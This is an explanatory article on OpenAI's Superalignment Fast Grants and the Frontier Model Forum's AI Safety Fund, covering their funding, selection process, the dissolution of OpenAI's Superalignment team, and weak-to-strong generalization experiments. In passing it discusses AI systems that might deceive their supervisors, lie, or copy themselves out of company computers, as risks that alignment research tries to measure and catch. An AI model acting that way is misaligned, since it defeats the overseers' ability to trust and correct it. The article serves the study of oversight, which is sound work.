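# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

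## What were the two programs, and why did AI companies start them in 2023?

The Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund were grant programs of about $10 million each that AI companies and allied donors set up in late 2023 to pay outside researchers to work on AI safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched the Fast Grants on 14 December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had set up the AI Safety Fund that October with four philanthropic donors, including Schmidt.

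Much of this work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. OpenAI uses "superalignment" for the harder case in which the system is much smarter than the people supervising it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A research agenda is a line of research whose practitioners share a problem and a set of methods. In a small field, a funder who chooses between agendas can have a good deal of influence, which is one reason people are suspicious of company funding. A conflict of interest exists when someone's financial or other stake could bias a judgment that others trust them to make impartially. A company that sells AI models has a stake in what researchers look for in them.

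### OpenAI's worry about human supervision

In 2023 OpenAI aligned ChatGPT largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The method depends on the raters' judgment, so if they prefer bad answers because they look good, the chatbot learns to give such answers.

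OpenAI argued in its announcement of the program, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, that human raters would eventually be unable to judge what AI systems produce. If a system far more capable than any person wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, nobody could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run, so nobody could supply the judgment that RLHF needs. OpenAI concluded that methods relying on human supervision "may no longer be sufficient." Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set up the grants, likewise wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) that RLHF works well for today's models but that superhuman ones would pose new problems.

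The point about the raters is hard to dispute, since people cannot grade work they cannot follow. But it doesn't show how soon this will become a problem or which research would prevent it. OpenAI had only a forecast about timing, that superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than people) could arrive within ten years.

OpenAI already had a team working on the problem. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), posted on 5 July, named Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the team's leaders. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the core technical challenges and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The company wrote in the post, without the caution it showed in December, that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

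The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, run it at very large scale, and have it work out how to align more capable successors. Part of Leike's reasoning was that if the system took over 99% of the tasks in alignment research, the people doing the remaining 1% could get through about a hundred times as much. If it took over 99.9%, they could get through about a thousand times as much.

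Everything then depends on whether people can trust the automated researcher, and the team split that question into stages:

- To train the system on work that people find hard to judge, other AI systems would help with the judging. Researchers call this scalable oversight. The team also wanted to learn how a model carries over what its supervisors taught it to tasks they cannot supervise.
- To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behavior, and for warning signs in the model's internal computations. The study of those computations goes by the name of interpretability.
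- To test the checks themselves, it would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught the worst of them.

In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan raised an awkward circularity in the plan. A system good enough to do alignment research has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong, a combination that sounds dangerous in itself. Filan also asked what would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could already make it safe. Leike answered that it would not need long-run goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a finished paper and proposing the next experiment. They could also separately measure how good it was at lying, or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helped. The remaining problem would be aligning its smarter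 successors, which it would work on one generation at a time. Filan was not fully satisfied, since choosing the next experiment well seems to require understanding the big picture. Leike conceded that nobody could know in advance the order in which models would acquire useful and dangerous skills.

OpenAI used the Fast Grants to fund work on parts of this plan by people outside the company. The topics it favored in December were close to the July list: interpretability, scalable oversight, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. Applicants did not have to adopt this agenda, because OpenAI also invited other topics, such as honesty and resistance to adversarial attack. Leike thought very few people worked on alignment compared with the number working to make AI more capable, and that the field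 was so unsettled that experts disagreed about what to do next. OpenAI therefore sought newcomers and did not require previous experience in alignment.

OpenAI disbanded the team that inspired the grants in May 2024, three months after applications closed, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised share and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The promise had been vague from the start. One of them said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. These sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute," which fits their account.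 Most said the team's trouble getting computing power got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and then had to take him back, but one said it went back to the beginning. If the majority is right, OpenAI offered $10 million to outsiders just as its own team was finding it harder to get computing power. This doesn't make the grants insincere, but it is a reason not to treat the company's July promises as a measure of what it went on to spend.

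### The Forum and the White House commitments

The AI Safety Fund had a more political origin. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight commitments:

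1. test models before release, partly with independent experts;
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. help third parties find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognize AI-generated content;
6. report publicly on what models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on risks to society;
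8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The large AI developers' commitments carried no penalties, but in the summer of 2023 the companies expected laws to follow. The administration presented the commitments as a first step toward binding rules, and was also preparing an executive order and seeking legislation. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same matters came into force.

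Five days later four of the seven founded the Forum. Under the second commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company had agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the founding statement, lists the Forum's tasks as advancing safety research, identifying good practice, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and supporting AI projects on large social problems. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excludes every model already on the market, and the White House commitments had much the same limit where they mentioned particular models. In ordinary use the term also covers the best current models.

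Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum a trade organization and perhaps the first true AI lobby. That description is compatible with the Forum's safety work, since a body that develops safety standards and shares them with policymakers is also well placed to influence the rules they write.

The AI Safety Fund followed in October. The Frontier Model Forum and its philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to it, as the Forum announced in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum said that models had improved quickly and academic research on their safety had to catch up. The Fund would therefore pay independent researchers mainly to develop new evaluations of potentially dangerous capabilities and new techniques for red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful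 behavior. The Forum also had a political reason, the fourth White House commitment, and called the Fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment."

That claim stretches the fourth commitment, whose full text asks companies to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs. A bounty pays someone for reporting a particular flaw in a particular product, whereas a research grant pays for a better way of testing models in general, which may or may not turn up flaws later. Google's *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* announced that the company was extending its bug bounty program to generative AI, which is much closer to the commitment's wording. The Fund fits better under the first and seventh commitments, which both include a promise to advance AI safety research.

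Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same distinction in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each. For the fourth commitment, they checked whether companies offered bounties, contests or prizes and whether existing bounty programs covered AI. They counted safety research under the seventh. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the top six were the six companies then in the Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined. The scores reflect only what companies published, so some of that lead may come from better disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was more critical on outside reporting of flaws, judging almost a year after the signing that few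 signatories had kept that promise.

The White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did for each one, partly so that the public could tell whether they had changed their behavior or only described what they would have done anyway. The Forum itself linked the AI Safety Fund to the pledge, and the order of events is consistent with that, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether they would have paid for the Fund without the pledge.

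### The donors

Eric Schmidt gave to both programs. He is a former chief executive and chairman of Google, one of the companies behind the AI Safety Fund. His share of the Fast Grants is uncertain. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, a summary of a news report, describes it as "a portion" of the $10 million. A commenter on a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic ventures. The 2023 announcement of the AI Safety Fund named Schmidt himself, but the program's current page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, instead lists Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization he founded with his wife Wendy.

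Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has funded AI safety projects for years and has also invested in the companies whose models the Fund's researchers would test. He was an early investor in and board member of DeepMind, which Google later bought, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round, according to Wikipedia's *Jaan Tallinn*. Anthropic cofounder Dario Amodei had approached him in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire," 2026).

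The other two donors are foundations funded by older technology fortunes. David Packard, who cofounded the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, set up the David and Lucile Packard Foundation with his wife. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is named after the founder of International Data Group, a technology publishing and market research company.

OpenAI ran the Fast Grants itself. The Forum had the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, run its fund day to day, then took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

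| | Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 December 2023 | October 2023 |
| Size | $10 million | More than $10 million |
| Funders | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Packard and McGovern foundations, Eric Schmidt (later listed as Schmidt Sciences), Jaan Tallinn |
| Administrator | OpenAI | Meridian at first; the Forum since Meridian's 2025 closure announcement |
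| Stated purpose | Technical research on aligning superhuman AI systems and making them safe | Independent research on AI safety, chiefly new evaluations and red-teaming techniques for frontier models |

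## How did the Superalignment Fast Grants choose and pay researchers?

OpenAI meant the Fast Grants to be easy to apply for and quick to pay. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could ask for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs, or for an ordinary grant if they needed something different. Applicants had a little over nine weeks, including the winter holidays, to meet the deadline of 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of that date. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney had less time, because the university submitted their applications centrally and wanted them by 9 February. It told its staff that the larger grants would run for one or two years.

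In *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, OpenAI told applicants to be brief and to describe their background, what exactly they planned to do, and why it mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Applicants could attach longer material, and one person could take part in several applications.

According to its *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, OpenAI would first approve a project provisionally, then check the details, give formal approval and sign an agreement with the recipient. It hoped to finish these steps and transfer the money within a month. Recipients had to send a short email every quarter and a writeup at the end, usually a paper, and OpenAI expected them to make their results public. It planned to pay some multi-year grants annually, after a light review of progress.

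Universities could add no more than 10% of a project's direct costs for overhead, such as buildings and administration. This is far less than US universities usually charge on federal grants. OpenAI also hoped to pay the half of each fellowship meant for computing directly to the student, so that the student rather than the university would decide how to use it.

The grants came with light conditions. OpenAI expected to treat most university money as a "gift," which in university usage generally means a donation with few conditions rather than a contract for particular results. The conditions it summarized for applicants include no right to approve or delay a paper, though it negotiated the actual agreements case by case. OpenAI had more influence when it chose the projects, and perhaps afterward through personal contact. It invited winners to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and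 planned office hours where they could discuss their work. This contact would help a newcomer a great deal, but it is also a good way for a funder to pass on its view of which problems are interesting.

### Designers, prizes and Schmidt's share

OpenAI credited 18 people on the announcement but did not explain what each had done. The list began with Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sherry Lachman, and included Sutskever, several alignment researchers, and Chris Clark, the treasurer and secretary of OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Aschenbrenner seems to have been the main organizer, writing on a personal website, "Excited to have made this happen," and thanking Schmidt for the support.

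The plan changed shortly before or after the launch. Five days before the announcement, Collin Burns, one of the 18, gave a talk about the team's first paper. In the talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023), Burns promised $7 million in grants and, separately, more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on that paper over the next year. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants, according to a note at the top of the talk's transcript. The two sums total a little over $9 million, so OpenAI either added some money or rounded up to reach the final $10 million.

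Switching from prizes to grants probably made the program more useful to the people OpenAI wanted to attract. A prize pays only after the work is done, so it favors researchers who already have a salary and computers. These prizes would also have rewarded work on a single topic, whereas the Fast Grants covered many. But with grants, OpenAI had to guess who would succeed instead of paying for results it could already see.

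It is harder to establish how much of the money came from Schmidt. The best evidence for the forum commenter's figure of at least half is in OpenAI's tax filings, which are public because a nonprofit heads its corporate structure. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 shows contributions of $5,023,159, up from $1,611 the year before. In 2024 they fell to $4,433. One gift of $5 million would explain the jump, and if it was Schmidt's, it would have covered half the program. OpenAI also indicated that it had to give the tax authority a schedule of its contributors for 2023 but not for 2024, which fits a single large gift. Charities like OpenAI's can leave donors' names out of the public copy.

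This evidence is circumstantial, since someone else could have given the money for another purpose. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports zero in gifts above a threshold of about $177,000 from any one private donor over five years. Schmidt could still have given the money through a donor-advised fund, as rich donors often do. These funds are accounts held at public charities, whose gifts would not count toward that total. About half is therefore the most likely figure for Schmidt's share, though neither side has confirmed it.

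### Fifty awards from 2,700 proposals

The only public figures on selection come from the University of Virginia, which announced in September 2024 that Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science there, had won a grant. According to its release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9%. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on those 50, the average award was $200,000, near the bottom of the range it had advertised for ordinary grants.

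OpenAI appears never to have confirmed these numbers, and a university has some reason to make its grant sound hard to win. But the numbers are consistent with OpenAI's tax return for 2024, which lists 14 payments under the heading "Superalignment Research Grant." The payments went to 13 American institutions and totaled $4,927,000.

| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
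| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 and $102,000 |
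| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

If each payment was one of the 50 awards, about $5.1 million was left for the other 36, or roughly $141,000 each, close to the value of a student fellowship. OpenAI may therefore have given about a dozen grants to American institutions and spent most of the remaining money on students.

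This is only a guess, because a single payment to a university could cover several researchers, or only the first year of a longer grant. The remaining money could have gone to independent researchers or to institutions abroad. OpenAI's nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organizations that year, so if OpenAI paid fellows directly, as it had hoped to, the money must have come from the company itself or been paid in a different year. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, which may be fellowships that OpenAI paid through the universities instead.

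Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the known money, and the top five universities received 68%. No institution received close to $2 million that year. The payments don't show whether OpenAI brought in newcomers, because even a Berkeley professor can be new to alignment.

The low acceptance rate also does not show that the winners were exceptionally good. OpenAI made applying easy, with a short form and no requirement of experience, so presumably many of the 2,700 proposals were weak. To answer everyone within four weeks, OpenAI would have had to get through about 135 proposals every working day, and it cannot have studied most of them closely unless it had a great many reviewers. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for speed, since a reviewer can reject a hopeless proposal quickly. But many decent proposals must also have competed for the 50 places, and a hurried reviewer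 choosing among those is likely to favor familiar names or topics.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI did not publish its reviewers' names or a scoring system. It credited 18 people on the announcement, but it is unclear whether they read applications. Applicants knew which topics interested the company and that a clear, concrete proposal would stand out, but not how much weight reviewers gave to factors such as originality or a researcher's record.

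OpenAI also appears not to have published a list of recipients. The nearest substitute is its tax return, signed in November 2025, about 20 months after OpenAI was due to choose the winners. The return lists institutions but not researchers or projects, and it leaves out about half the money. Universities and researchers have filled in some of the gaps by announcing their own grants, but the projects that were publicized may not be typical.

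As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how it divided the money among research topics, or how many winners were new to the field, although bringing in new people was one of its stated aims. Outsiders also can't tell whether reviewers had ties to the people they funded, which is possible in such a small field, or check project by project who kept the promise to publish. OpenAI could have cleared up much of this by publishing a one-page list of names, project titles and amounts.

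A list of winners would not show whether OpenAI had turned down good proposals because they might embarrass the company. The evidence would be among the roughly 2,650 proposals it rejected, and funders rarely publish those. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling an honest selection from a biased one.

### After OpenAI dissolved the team

OpenAI's timetable called for it to tell applicants its decisions by 17 March 2024 and pay most winners by mid-April. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team that May, and Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that it would fold the team into its broader research efforts. Leike, who resigned along with Sutskever, complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune (2024) reported that by late August Burns had also left, along with the researchers Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik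 Kirchner and the cofounder John Schulman. Within nine months of launching the grant program, OpenAI had lost at least three of the people it credited with the program, Sutskever, Leike and Burns.

OpenAI had promised the team computing power, but a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure is secondhand, but it agrees with what Kahn's sources had said. The shortage also mattered to outside researchers. University labs can try out ideas on small models, and they might have hoped that OpenAI would test the promising ones on its largest. With so little computing power, the team could have done little of that, even before OpenAI dissolved it.

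OpenAI honored at least some of the awards. Its nonprofit paid out the $4.9 million during 2024, about 65% of everything it gave away that year. The return does not list the dates of individual payments, so some may have gone out before the team broke up. But the University of Virginia announced Meng's grant four months after the breakup and said the project would begin soon. OpenAI may have been slow to decide or pay, or the university may have been slow with the paperwork. The other half of the $10 million does not appear in the nonprofit's filings for 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence that OpenAI held anything back, because the company itself does not have to publish its grants.

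Grant payments could continue after the research team had gone, but the office hours and the Slack workspace depended on researchers with the time and interest to talk to winners. Some of the researchers most likely to do this had left by the end of the summer. Someone also had to read the quarterly emails and review the longer grants before each annual payment, and OpenAI has not made clear who took over this work.

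OpenAI had told students that it hoped to continue the fellowships if the first year went well, but it appears never to have run a second round. It later joined the Alignment Project, a grant program run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications and asked 101 applicants for full proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed. AISI funded 60 and published its criteria and a full list of the winners.

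## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and why did OpenAI put it first?

Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model outperforms the weaker supervisor that labeled its training data, was first on OpenAI's list of topics for the Fast Grants to fund. OpenAI hoped that people could one day supervise superhuman systems in this way. People would make mistakes when judging a system's work, but the system would learn what they meant without copying the mistakes.

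Nobody could test this directly in 2023 because there was no superhuman system to supervise. Collin Burns and eleven colleagues at OpenAI instead had a small language model supervise a large one, with the small model standing in for people and the large one for the superhuman system. OpenAI published their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, on the day it announced the grants.

The large model might just learn to copy its supervisor, since training pushes it to match the small model's labels, mistakes included. But it might do better than the small model, because it has already learned a great deal from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked for. The supervisor would then only have to show the model which of its existing skills to use.

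### The experiment

Burns and colleagues followed the same basic procedure for each task:

1. They took a small pretrained model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples with correct labels. This model became the weak supervisor.
2. They had the weak supervisor label a fresh set of examples. Many of its labels were wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels alone.
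4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, is a rough measure of the best the large model can do.

They then tested all three models on new examples and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

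If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 84% and the strong ceiling 90%, the student has gained 24 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.8. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

A student with a high PGR can still make a lot of mistakes. The student in this example is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the same model trained on correct labels, so it makes 60% more errors. That might be acceptable in a model that sorts product reviews, but not in one that decides whether code is safe to run.

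All the language models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from this family about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The team set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets while developing its methods, which reduces the chance that it tuned the methods to the final tests.

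### Results on language, chess and reward modeling

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The team turned each one into yes-or-no questions, so that guessing would score 50%. In chess, the models had to find the best next move in puzzles from the website Lichess. In reward modeling, they had to predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred, as the reward model does in RLHF.

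| Task | PGR with weak labels alone | PGR with the confidence loss | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | About 25% or 50% for a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4 | Nearly 80% | Bootstrapping, slightly |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the gap was small | Not reported | Bootstrapping, especially for large students |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | No improvement | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

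Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by widely varying amounts. Even the main figure for language tasks is uncertain. Burns and colleagues wrote in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, but their detailed results give a median of about 25% for what seems to be the same comparison, between the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The lower figure is probably better, since they also used a value of about 0.2 elsewhere in the paper.

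In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap under a given supervisor, while in the language tasks they recovered more. The team therefore tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a somewhat larger one, which then supervises a still larger one. OpenAI's plan to align AI systems one generation at a time uses the same idea, so the experiment was also a modest test of that plan. Bootstrapping helped considerably in chess but did not help in reward modeling.

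The weak result on reward modeling supports the team's warning that RLHF may work poorly on superhuman models. But it also means the team's methods did worst on the task closest to how companies align chatbots. Burns and coauthor Pavel Izmailov admitted in a February 2024 talk, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that they had some ideas about the cause but did not really understand it.

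The team raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations in the dataset, without telling it which answers people had preferred. When the team also stopped the training at the best possible moment, PGR reached 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have with a real superhuman system.

### How the confidence loss works

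A loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. In the basic method, the loss measures how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels, so the student pays a penalty for disagreeing even when the supervisor is wrong. The auxiliary confidence loss gives the student some credit for sticking to its own best guess:

Loss = (1 − α) × CE(prediction, weak label) + α × CE(prediction, student's own rounded answer)

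CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula has the same effect as training the student on a blend of the weak label and its own answer.

Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 30% and the student assigns it 80%. The basic method trains the student toward 30%. The confidence loss rounds the student's 80% up to 100% and, with α at 0.75, sets the target at 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100%, or 82.5%, so the student still answers "yes" with slightly more confidence.

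The danger is that the student will become more confident in its mistakes. To reduce this risk, the team raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student could learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions carried much weight. The team also set the cutoff for rounding so that exactly half of the examples in each batch counted as "yes." This keeps the student from drifting toward the same answer every time, but it requires knowing roughly how often each answer is correct and is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

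The method worked best when the gap between supervisor and student was very large, and did slightly worse than the basic method for smaller students. In the December 2023 talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns said results improved on about three quarters of the language datasets. The method shows that a simple change can make a big difference, but the team did not recommend using it in practice.

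### Why a student can beat its supervisor

With unlimited data and training time, a student trained with the basic method should end up copying its supervisor exactly, and PGR would be zero. The gain therefore depends on the student copying its supervisor imperfectly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modeling. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors.

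They also found, unexpectedly, that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though a larger model should be better at copying those mistakes.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. The team made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. The student could largely ignore random errors because they had no pattern to learn, but it quickly learned errors that followed a simple rule, such as mislabeling the longest questions.

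Theorists have since tried to say exactly when a student will win. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) surveys several answers, including one in which the student improves because it cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Another links the student's gain to its "misfit," meaning how much it still disagrees with the supervisor after training. The simplest version is for models that predict numbers. It assumes that the student can represent the truth, that it can also represent any average of two functions it can represent, and that it settles on the closest match to its supervisor that it can manage. Then:

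student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between the two

All three quantities are averages of squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 25 and the disagreement is 9, the student's error is at most 16. The reason is geometric and similar to Pythagoras's theorem. Of all the functions the student can learn, it learns the one closest to the supervisor. The true function is also one the student can learn, so the student must be closer to the truth than the supervisor is.

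The result depends heavily on these assumptions. A student gains nothing from disagreeing with its supervisor if it disagrees because it has learned the wrong task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed the requirement about averages and extended the analysis to other losses. They found that more confident predictions can help the student under cross-entropy, which fits OpenAI's experience with the confidence loss.

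Some researchers have asked whether the student needs to be stronger than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher, and focuses on how many fresh examples the teacher labels. It also examines a larger student, for which both the number of examples and the student's size matter. These results are for simple regression models, which are very different from a language model that people have to trust.

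### Where the analogy breaks down

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment may be easier than the real problem in some ways. For example, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing, while the large models in the experiment had no such training in predicting small models. A superhuman system might therefore copy human errors much more readily than GPT-4 copied a GPT-2-level model's errors.

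The team tested an extreme case by adding the weak supervisor's answer to the end of every question, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by copying that answer. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 with the basic method, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Real human errors would be harder to copy, but the result shows how much the main findings depend on the student being bad at imitation.

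The team also worried that the large models had already seen the answers. Simple science questions, for example, very probably appear in GPT-4's pretraining data. People cannot write down superhuman knowledge for a model to read, so a superhuman system would have to acquire it another way, and that knowledge might be harder to draw out.

To check this, the team used AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, to supervise newer models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. This is good evidence that a model does not need to have seen labeled answers in pretraining to outperform its supervisor. But people can easily recognize most of the objects in these images, so the test does not show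 what would happen with knowledge that people lack.

Some kind of pretraining does seem essential. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) combines theory with tests of hundreds of language model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training). It reports that the ability to outdo a weak supervisor appears fairly abruptly as pretraining progresses, and that without pretraining, the noise in the supervisor's labels overwhelms the student. This fits OpenAI's view that the supervisor draws out knowledge the student already has, but it does not settle whether superhuman knowledge would be as easy to draw out.

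OpenAI's larger plan also depends on assumptions that the experiment did not test. Burns and colleagues assumed that pretrained models would be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so would not be deceiving anyone before alignment began. If a model were trying to mislead its supervisors, a good score on tasks where people can check its answers would be much less reassuring. They also assumed that the first systems able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman.

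### Objections and replies

At the December 2023 talk, an audience member asked Burns whether the strong model might do better without the weak supervision. Burns conceded that prompting, which means just asking the model, was competitive for the largest models. The team suspected that prompting benefits even more than fine-tuning from answers the model has seen in pretraining, so prompting's advantage may disappear for superhuman tasks. This is plausible, but the team had not tested it. The paper's chess results are worse for the method, because training under very weak supervisors made some students perform worse than the same model with no extra training.

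Another audience member asked how real supervisors, who can't check the answers as the experimenters could, would know that a model had generalized as they intended. Burns suggested measuring how many different ways of generalizing would fit the supervisors' labels. If several would fit, and they led to very different predictions, people should not trust the result. Burns called this mostly future work. EleutherAI, one of the grant recipients, has argued that people would still need some source of correct answers more reliable than ordinary human judgment. If so, weak-to-strong generalization cannot replace better human oversight.

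According to a November 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the effect must fail once the gap grows large enough. The writer compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who expects grammatical sentences will ignore most of the typos, but a powerful enough learner will eventually learn to predict them too. The writer also expects the student to reach at most about the best human performance, because it seems to be recovering behavior it saw in pretraining.

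Izmailov had answered a similar question in the February 2024 talk, saying that a superhuman model should already have a clear concept of things like harm or unsafe code, and people only need to point to it. Burns added that a model that is lying should know that it is lying, so the task is to get it to admit this. This answer is partly persuasive, but human labels may not be enough to single out the right concept. "What is true" and "what a person would believe" produce the same labels on examples that people judge correctly, so a model could learn either one.

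Experiments also suggest that the basic method works poorly on unfamiliar data. This matters because supervising superhuman work means going from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. It presumably helps less when all the supervisors make the same mistake, as people might when judging work none of them understands.

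### Work after the first paper

EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with freely available models, using one with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) to supervise one with eight billion. The students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. The confidence loss helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough that it could have been chance. OpenAI's results also show little benefit for models of this size.

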